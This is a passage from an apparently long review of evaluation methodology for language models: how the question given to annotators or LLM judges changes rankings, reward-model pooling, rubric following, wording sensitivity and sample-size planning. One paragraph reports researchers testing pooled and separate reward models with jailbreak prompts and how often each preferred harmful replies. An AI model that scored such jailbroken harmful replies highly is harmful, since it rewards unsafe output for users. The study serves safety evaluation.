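A method that isn't given the question has to pick the same winner for all four questions. On the CNN/Daily Mail articles, the best such method would always pick GPT-4 over FlanT5, which matches the annotators' preference on all four questions, and GPT-4 over StableLM, which matches it on three. Annotators preferred StableLM to FlanT5 on two questions and FlanT5 to StableLM on the other two, so either pick is right twice. The method can therefore be right at most 9 times out of 12, or 75%.

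ROUGE-1 can't have exceeded that ceiling, so it must have been right in at least 19 of the 24 comparisons on the other two collections. GPT-4 received the questions but did no better overall, so its 78% is not evidence that it followed them.

Three of the 12 human results were contests between StableLM and FlanT5 so close that they could be due to chance. Excluding them raises the share of results that a fixed answer can match to eight of nine, all except StableLM's win over GPT-4 on main details. An evaluator testing a judge on these summaries could therefore find it almost always right and overlook its failure on the one clear reversal. Shaib and colleagues don't report which comparisons each method got wrong, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 as a judge detected that reversal.

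Larger validation sets can have the same weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods blind to the quality they were supposed to judge still reproduced 55 to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

### Examples in which the context decides the answer

In the paired examples that Pitis and colleagues generated, the two contexts favour opposite replies, so a judge that ignores the context is right exactly half the time. Each context is either a criterion, such as a formal and technical tone, or a situation, such as a marketing manager preparing a product launch. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test pairs that the researchers kept out of training.

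| | No context | Criterion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after further training | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 examples) | – | 97% | 95% |

All the models used the context, but they did better when it named a criterion than when it described a situation. A situation requires the judge to work out which qualities matter. People did almost equally well with both, so the situations evidently contained enough information. The researchers designed the examples to be easy once the context was known, so accuracy would probably be lower on real requests.

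Pitis and colleagues also show mathematically how a judge's error splits into two parts. Let Δ_c be how much more useful reply A is than reply B in the true context c, and let Δ̂_c be the judge's estimate of that difference. If the judge assumes a context ĉ, then

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error in judging within the true context, and the second is the error from assuming the wrong context. Suppose A is better by 1 for a doctor, and the judge's estimates are 0.8 for a doctor and −1 for a patient. If the user is a doctor but the judge assumes a patient, the total error is 2, of which 0.2 comes from misjudging the replies and 1.8 from assuming the wrong user. Telling the judge who is asking removes the 1.8, provided that the judge uses the information.

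Some models barely changed their preferences when the question changed. In one test, researchers added an instruction to look for bad examples and give poor replies higher ratings, which should reverse a judge's preferences. GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with Chatbot Arena voters fell from 72% to 39%, while a complete reversal would have taken it to 28%. Agreement fell only from 73% to 70% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 77% to 72% for the reward model UltraRM.

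Further training on examples with context partly solved the problem. The Mistral reward model's accuracy rose from 68% to 79% on a separate collection not used for training. When instructed to favour bad replies, it agreed with voters 52% of the time, down from 65% before the extra training. That is an improvement, but a model that fully followed the instruction would have disagreed with most voters.

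Working out an unstated context may be harder than judging within a known one. When GPT-4 guessed a context from a Chatbot Arena prompt and its two replies, the retrained model's agreement with voters rose only from 77% to 78%. When GPT-4 was also told which reply the voter had chosen, agreement rose to 91%. The 91% figure is too optimistic, because a context written with knowledge of the voter's choice can reveal that choice.

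### Reward models trained on several questions

An evaluator can tell an automated judge which question to answer, but an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and the reply. If its training data mixes annotators' answers to several questions, it cannot tell them apart. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, which includes the annotator's identity as well as the question.

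The news summaries show what happens when the answers are pooled. StableLM beat GPT-4 69% of the time on main details and 5% of the time on fewest unnecessary details. If a share s of the pooled judgements comes from the main-details question and the rest from the other, StableLM's win rate is

0.69s + 0.05(1 − s).

StableLM wins more than 50% of the time only if s is more than about 70%. With equal shares, it wins 37% of the time. A reward model trained on that equal mix would favour summaries like GPT-4's, even for a reader who wanted the main details.

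With more than two options, the result also depends on how each one does against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning, which fits Bradley-Terry scores, ranks options by their Borda count. This is the average probability that an option beats another one:

BC(a) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ P(a beats b),

where the sum covers the other n − 1 options. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

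This happens because fitting adjusts each option's score until its predicted total of wins matches the total in the data. An option with more wins overall therefore gets a higher score, whichever opponents it beat. As a result, an option that beats every other option head to head can still rank below one of them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also discusses this known weakness of the Borda count.

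For example, suppose 72% of the pooled judgements of the three summarisers come from the question about main details and 28% from the one about unnecessary details.

| | Against StableLM | Against GPT-4 | Against FlanT5 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | – | 51% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | – | 72% | 61% |

StableLM narrowly beats both rivals, but GPT-4 gets the higher score because it beats FlanT5 by more. StableLM's score would overtake GPT-4's only if more than about 74% of the judgements came from the main-details question. A real reward model scores individual texts instead of whole language models, but it also averages over the missing question.

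The Borda count also loses information about how much a choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the minority who need a grant, the information is very valuable. Including it could benefit users more on average, but a reward model trained on their choices would learn to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

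To test the effect of pooling, researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness judgements in HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness judgements and a third on both. They tested the models using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
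| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model retained most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful reply higher far more often than the model trained on harmlessness did. In HH-RLHF, a provocative prompt is a clue that the annotator was judging harmlessness. Pooling might have done more damage if annotators had answered both questions about the same conversations, because the prompt would then not have indicated which question they were answering.

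Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models to give a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests the preference depends on something missing from the data. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. In another version, ranking replies by the low end of their range reduced the preference for harmful replies from 32% to 13% without lowering accuracy on helpfulness.

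A more direct solution is to give the reward model the question. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a reward model that takes a written principle as input, and reports that it followed principles about as well as GPT-4.1. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that two popular tests of reward models mostly measure correctness, and introduces a set of 487 examples on other principles, including whether a response leaves out key information or includes irrelevant information. These two principles are close to the criteria that reversed the order of StableLM and GPT-4.

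### Following a stated criterion

Recent tests give automated judges explicit criteria and compare their judgments with human ones on each criterion. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on pairs of replies to questions about images. Three annotators judged each pair on criteria such as completeness, factual accuracy and clarity. The researchers mostly kept pairs on which different criteria favoured different replies.

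The best model got every criterion right for 33% of pairs on open-ended tasks and 53% on reasoning tasks. Pairs had between three and four criteria on average, so these figures would imply about 70% and 80% accuracy per criterion if errors were independent. The test was unusually hard because the researchers had dropped pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. The models tested, which included o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best.

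*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. The study kept medical replies the same and reversed the meaning of the criterion, which should turn a pass into a fail or vice versa. The verdict changed for only 17% of replies by one model and 32% by another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current leading models. For some replies, the same verdict may also have been correct both times. A reply that mentions no drug dose, for example, would fail a criterion requiring the correct dose and could also fail one requiring an incorrect dose.

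A current model did far better when the instruction covered every case. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied lists of criteria that don't specify how to weigh them against each other. In their example, one reply about travelling to a campus names two options and mentions the cost, while the other is shorter and recommends a single option. If the instruction rewards all four qualities without ranking them, neither reply clearly wins.

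OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 pairs with conflicting criteria, each in both orders. One version of the instruction allowed a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. With this rule, the model never picked a winner in the 400 conflicting cases, and it answered all 400 control cases correctly. Without the rule, it picked a winner in 176 of the conflicting cases (44%), and in 119 of those it did not state the trade-off it had assumed. The answer format also changed with the instruction, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

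Six older judges without step-by-step reasoning broke the rule even when given the correct result for each criterion, picking a winner in 9 to 81% of conflicts. Whenever a model chose the same reply whichever order the replies appeared in, that reply had won on more criteria, although the instruction forbade deciding by counting criteria. Reasoning versions of three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

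A judge can follow the rule and still disagree with people about the criteria. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of chatbot replies on which four people had agreed that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. GPT-6.1 Sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements. All 16 verdicts were consistent with the model's own assessments of the three qualities, so it had applied the rule correctly, but its assessments differed from the annotators'.

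People differ from one another in the same way. When Pan and colleagues applied the rule to an annotator's own scores for each criterion, the result contradicted that annotator's overall preference in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. The rate rose to 28.8% when they used the average scores of three other annotators instead. So even a judge that perfectly reproduced the average annotator's scores for each criterion would often mispredict an individual's preference.

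A judge's overall verdict may also have little to do with the criteria in its instruction. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' own scores on the separate criteria could explain from 10% (for a version of DeepSeek-R1) to 74% (for GPT-4o mini) of the variation in their overall verdicts. Where the share is low, an evaluator can't assume that adding a criterion will change the verdict in the expected way.

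### Different wordings of the same question

A good judge should change its answer when the meaning of the question changes, but not when only the wording does. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judges gave the same answers when only the wording changed, using 880 items. One pair of instructions was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" On other items, judges had to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, pick the more relevant of two passages, or pick the better of two replies.

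Each judge answered both wordings twice. The researchers compared each judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings and across repeats of the same wording, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the drop met the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect on coherence ratings was about three times the next largest. Choices between two outputs were therefore more stable than ratings, although the tasks also differed in content.

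In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges two versions of a rating scale. The verbal descriptions were the same, but the numbers were reversed, so the best rating was 5 in one version and 1 in the other. After converting the scores to a common scale, they measured each judge's agreement with itself across the two versions and compared it with its agreement when it repeated the original. Reversing the scale reduced agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and test.

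When Gemma-4-31B scored a set of news summaries again on the original scale, it gave the same score 98% of the time, compared with 81% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. The reversal accounted for most of Gemma's inconsistency but little of GPT-5.4's, although the two judges were almost equally consistent on the reversed scale. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both versions of the scale, which requires one extra evaluation per output.

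Scores can be inconsistent without changing which model wins. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges and found that prompt design rarely affected how accurately they classified answers as right or wrong, but detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 29 percentage points. A stricter prompt keeps two models in the same order if it lowers their scores equally, but it could change the order if one model's answers are more often borderline.

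Newer judges are not clearly more robust to irrelevant changes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests for biases such as favouring an output because of its position. The tests changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. They did not vary the question, so a judge could do poorly on them and still follow a stated criterion.

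Sensitivity to a stated purpose can also be a fault. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Changing the task affected the choices far more than paraphrasing did. This may be reasonable when the question is which country has the more interesting culture, but two different tasks also produced significantly different choices in 31% of the tests on more factual questions, such as which country has the higher life expectancy. A judge whose answer changes with the purpose may therefore be responding to the purpose without applying it correctly, and only human judgements collected for the same purpose can show whether the change was right.

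## Designing an evaluation when the question matters

An evaluator who wants judgements for a particular purpose first has to choose between asking a single general question, such as "Which summary is better?", and asking several specific ones, for example about coverage, accuracy and unnecessary detail.

### One general question or several specific ones

A general question takes little of annotators' time, because they give only one answer per pair. It also suits poems, emails and spreadsheets, so different studies can use the same wording. Its biggest advantage is that annotators can penalise faults nobody thought to list. In GDPval, which compares AI work with professionals' work, stray black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. An evaluator listing criteria in advance would probably have included correct calculations but not black squares. Because the experts ranked whole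 pieces of work, the squares could count against GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the experts' written reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. A prompt that told the model to check its layouts removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Two studies that ask the same question may still measure different things, because their annotators may weigh qualities differently. This can happen even when the question names a criterion. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found fifty questions that combined two to four qualities. For instance, a question about fluency might ask how grammatical and readable a text is. They cite evidence that answers to such questions vary more, because one person cares more about grammar and another about readability.

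Specific questions make it clearer what annotators judged, and a client who cares only about coverage can use that result alone. But if one model covers more and the other is more concise, the answers don't show which summary a reader would choose. The result also depends on which qualities the evaluator lists. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2021) describes a study that compared computer-generated poems in standard Finnish with dialect versions of them. When annotators rated the poems on scales for qualities such as understandability and imagery, standard Finnish scored higher every time. When they saw both versions and chose the one they associated with a given quality, they more often chose the dialect version for originality and creativity. Both the answer format and the qualities changed, so either could explain the reversal.

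Careful, specific questions can also be expensive. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a method for finding factual errors that took an annotator 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30 for each 300-word text. They also report that annotators' answers about different qualities influence each other less when researchers collect them in separate tasks, which adds to the cost.

For most decisions, the best compromise is probably to ask annotators one general question about a stated use, plus the two or three specific questions most likely to change which model is chosen. Asking them to explain their answers briefly can reveal faults that the specific questions miss.

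### Defining the quality first

A specific question can still be vague. "Main details" might mean the facts a historian would want or the facts a traveler would need to decide whether to cancel a flight. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate AI should borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They recommend defining the broad idea explicitly before writing instructions for annotators.

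Keeping these steps separate lets people who know the subject but not the technology object to the definition. If the evaluator skips the first step, annotators have to supply their own definitions. Wallach and colleagues give the example of two popular tests for stereotypes in language models. The crowd workers who helped build the tests had no precise definition of a stereotype, so they could disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group was one.

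The evaluator can then check whether the answers measure what the definition describes. If annotators' judgements of coverage mostly follow length, those judgements may be measuring length instead. Valid judgements should also predict something outside the evaluation, such as whether readers of a summary can answer questions about the event. Wallach and colleagues call these checks discriminant and predictive validity. They add that a question may work in one setting but not in another, so evaluators need to repeat the checks when the purpose changes.

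This argument supports specific questions, but it doesn't rule out a general one. An evaluator can define overall preference as the choice a particular kind of user would make for a particular use. Wallach and colleagues argue from principle and don't test whether evaluations designed this way lead to better decisions.

### Questions based on real work

GDPval takes its questions from requests that professionals might receive on the job. Experts read each request and its reference files before ranking the work, so in effect they decide which piece best fulfils the request.

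A ranking doesn't show how bad the losing work was, so Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts grade a sample of GPT-5's losses to human professionals. About 3% of these ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% meant the work was unfit for use. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. The remaining 48% or so were for work that was usable but weaker than the human's.

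GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against the professionals. If the sample of losses was typical, at most about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. GPT-5 therefore usually loses if the question is whether its work is better than a professional's, but usually passes if the question is whether a client could use it.

A win rate below 50% can also be high enough for some decisions. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need to try a model once, check the result and redo the task if the result wasn't good enough:

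expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

Here M is the model's working time, R the time for checking, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. Since M was only a few minutes, trying the model saves time if w is above about 28%. By this estimate, trying GPT-4o, with its win rate of 12.5%, would have wasted time, and trying o4-mini, with 29%, would have made little difference. The formula leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, and it assumes that experts would redo the task from scratch whenever the model's version was worse than a professional's.

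GDPval also doesn't test how well a model finds out what a client wants, because each request contains the full context. GPT-5 did worse when the requests were cut to an average of 42% of their original length. The ranking doesn't measure how well a model responds to a client's corrections either.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses real paid freelance projects. Evaluators judge whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The share of projects that pass doesn't show how close the failures came. If two agents fall short on the same project, both count as failures, although a client who planned to finish the project might strongly prefer one agent's work.

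### A procedure for comparing questions

Suppose a newspaper wants to choose between two summarisers for its night editors, who decide which stories to give to a reporter.

1. **Name the decision and the user.** The evaluator should choose articles that the night editors would actually receive, unlike the story about a Facebook search tool that Shaib and colleagues included in their news-monitoring test.

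2. **Write the question from that use.** For example: "You are deciding which stories need a reporter tonight. Which summary would help you more?" A specific question could be about missing facts. A small trial will show where the wording is unclear. Elangovan and colleagues cite research showing that even "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves annotators wondering whether a wolf counts, or a dog that is only partly visible. The same research suggests having annotators find unclear cases and then adding some of them to the guidelines as examples.

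3. **Keep the outputs fixed.** Each model should summarise each article once, and every group of annotators should judge the same summaries.

4. **Assign annotators to questions at random.** If each annotator answers only one question, earlier answers to a different question can't influence later ones. Schoch and colleagues cite a study of questionnaires in which people stayed too close to their previous answer when the next question was similar. Random assignment also prevents the evaluator from giving one question to more experienced annotators.

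5. **Include an equivalent rewording.** Another group could choose the summary that would help *less*. The evaluator should first check with a few annotators that they regard this as the same comparison. If the preferred model changes between these two versions, the likely cause is a framing effect.

6. **Show the article when the criterion requires it.** Annotators need the article to judge accuracy or missing facts. Night editors, however, may see only the summary, so the general question should probably reproduce that. If one group sees the article and another doesn't, the evaluator can't tell whether the question or the article caused a difference. A further group that answers the general question with the article on the screen would separate the two effects.

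7. **Report the ranking under every question.** This includes questions that made no difference. The evaluator should also decide in advance which comparison matters most. With three models and four questions, there are 18 ways to compare one pair of models under two questions, and some may look like reversals by chance. Gehrmann and colleagues note that researchers don't always apply a stricter standard when they run many tests.

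If the newspaper has already chosen one use, it can ask about that use alone and doesn't need every group. The full procedure is for evaluators who want to know how much their conclusion depends on the question.

A small difference between two equivalent wordings doesn't rule out a framing effect, because the evaluation may have been too small to detect one. If the true difference is zero and the models are about evenly matched, ruling out an effect of ten points takes about 430 independent judgements for each wording, and ruling out five points takes about 1,700.

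### Testing for a reversal

To establish a ranking reversal, the evaluator has to show that a model's win rate is above 50% under one question and below 50% under the other. If a model wins 90% of the time under one question and 60% under the other, the question has a large effect, but the same model is ahead both times. The simplest test for a reversal is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for each win rate and check that one lies entirely above 50% and the other entirely below it.

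The evaluator can work out the required sample in advance. The usual targets are 5% significance, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and 80% power. To show that two win rates p₁ and p₂ differ from each other, the number of judgements per question is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To show that a single win rate p differs from 50%, the number is approximately

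n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

The table applies both formulas to the two reversals that Shaib and colleagues reported and to an invented case in between, assuming that the true win rates equal the ones shown. For StableLM against GPT-4 on main details, it uses the 69% in their chart rather than the 76% in their text, which is probably a mistake. With 76%, the last row would be about 9, 21 and 27.

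| True win rates | To show that they differ | To show that the first differs from 50% | To show that the second differs from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% and 47% | 800 per question | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| 60% and 40% | 95 per question | 195 | 195 |
| 21% and 69% | 13 per question | 21 | 52 |

In all three cases, showing a reversal takes more judgements than showing that the question has an effect. Thirteen judgements per question would probably be enough to detect the charted difference between 21% and 69%, although the formula is rough for such small samples. But a model with a true win rate of 69% would typically win about nine of those 13 comparisons, and an evenly matched model could also win nine by chance.

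The sample sizes in the last two columns give each test an 80% chance of success on its own, but if the tests are independent, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. Raising that to 80% for the closest pair would take about 1,600 judgements under the first question and 2,900 under the second. With 100 articles, Shaib and colleagues had little chance of establishing that reversal. Liu and colleagues' power estimates for summarisers also suggest that close comparisons need far more data.

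Asking both questions about the same articles helps to show that the two win rates differ, but it doesn't help to show that either rate is above or below 50%, because testing one rate against 50% uses the answers to only one question.

If the evaluator excludes ties, these numbers refer only to judgements in which the annotator preferred one model. If ties were as common as in Mikhailov and colleagues' safety judgements, the evaluator would have to collect more than 22,000 judgements to get 1,200 usable ones.

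Such a large study is rarely worthwhile for a practical choice. If readers prefer one summariser 54% of the time, they lose little if the evaluator picks the other, and price or speed may matter more. An evaluator can decide in advance that, for example, only a win rate of at least 60% would justify a switch, and collect enough judgements to detect a preference of that size.

### Why repeated judgements count for less

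The sample sizes above assume independent judgements. Three annotators who compare the same two summaries respond to the same strengths and mistakes, so their answers will tend to match. Similarly, an annotator who likes short summaries will favour the shorter one across articles.

If the evaluator collects n judgements in groups of m, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

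independent ones. A group can be all the judgements of one article or all those by one annotator. The correlation ρ measures how similar judgements in the same group are, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match.

Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, nine for each task. If judgements on the same task had a correlation of 0.3, those 1,980 comparisons would be worth about 580 independent ones. Collecting more judgements on the same tasks would help less and less, because at that correlation, however many are collected, the judgements on one task are worth no more than about 3.3 independent ones.

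Even a small correlation between judgements from the same annotator can matter. Suppose 20 annotators each judge 40 articles under one question, and the correlation within an annotator is 0.05. Their 800 judgements provide only as much information as about 270 independent ones. If 200 annotators judged four articles each, the 800 judgements would be equivalent to almost 700 independent ones. Using many annotators for a few articles each therefore gives a better estimate of what people in general prefer, although recruiting and training them costs more.

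The number of annotators matters especially when each person answers only one question. With three annotators per question, the six people can be divided between the two questions in 20 ways. Suppose everyone in one group favours model A more strongly than anyone in the other. Even if the question had no effect, a random division would separate them this completely in 2 of the 20 cases, or 10% of the time. Three annotators per question therefore can't establish an effect on people in general at the 5% level with this test, however many articles they judge. With four per question, the chance of such a separation falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

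When an evaluation has several judgements per article and per annotator, the evaluator has to account for both kinds of grouping. One way is to draw whole articles and whole annotators at random, recalculate the win rates, and repeat this many times to see how much the results vary.

### What researchers report

Few published evaluations contain enough information to check these points. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, all from leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. About 52% of the papers included guidelines for annotators, and the same share gave some justification for the qualities they evaluated or the method they used. Only 26% supported their choice of qualities with earlier research.

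Mei and colleagues looked for 20 items in each paper and gave credit for any information on an item, however incomplete. Even so, half of the papers covered no more than seven items. The coders agreed only moderately on yes-or-no items in a trial (a kappa of 0.51), so the percentages are approximate.

Earlier surveys looked specifically for the question annotators answered.

| Survey | What the researchers looked for | Share that reported it |
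|---|---|---|
| Howcroft and colleagues | Exact question, in 478 evaluations from 165 papers (2000–2019) | 35% |
| Schoch and colleagues | Exact question, in 51 studies (2019–2020) | 16% |
| Mei and colleagues | Any guidelines for annotators, in 284 papers (2024–2025) | 52% |
| Mei and colleagues | Image or code of the annotation screen, in the same papers | 28% |

These figures don't show that reporting has improved, because a paper can describe its guidelines without giving the exact question. Howcroft and colleagues also counted each quality separately, so a paper that evaluated three qualities counted three times. Gehrmann and colleagues mistakenly cite the 35% as a share of papers. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also found that most of the 23 papers they examined on creative writing by computers didn't make clear what the annotators had been asked.

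Sample sizes are a further weakness. None of the 284 papers used a power calculation to choose its sample size, and only about 10% reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human judgements. Papers that reported their sample sizes had a median of three annotators and 170 items. If each item provided one independent pairwise judgement, 170 items would be enough to detect a win rate of about 61% or more with 80% power. A study of that size could therefore miss many reversals between closely matched models.

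Better reporting would take little space. Mei and colleagues show that most of the essential details of their own study fit into one paragraph. Howcroft and colleagues recommend publishing the full question with its possible answers, and putting the complete instructions in an appendix. Schoch and colleagues also recommend reporting the order of the questions and the number each annotator answered. An evaluator who compares several questions should also publish the individual judgements, each labelled with its question, article and annotator, so that readers can calculate the ranking for the question that matters to them.
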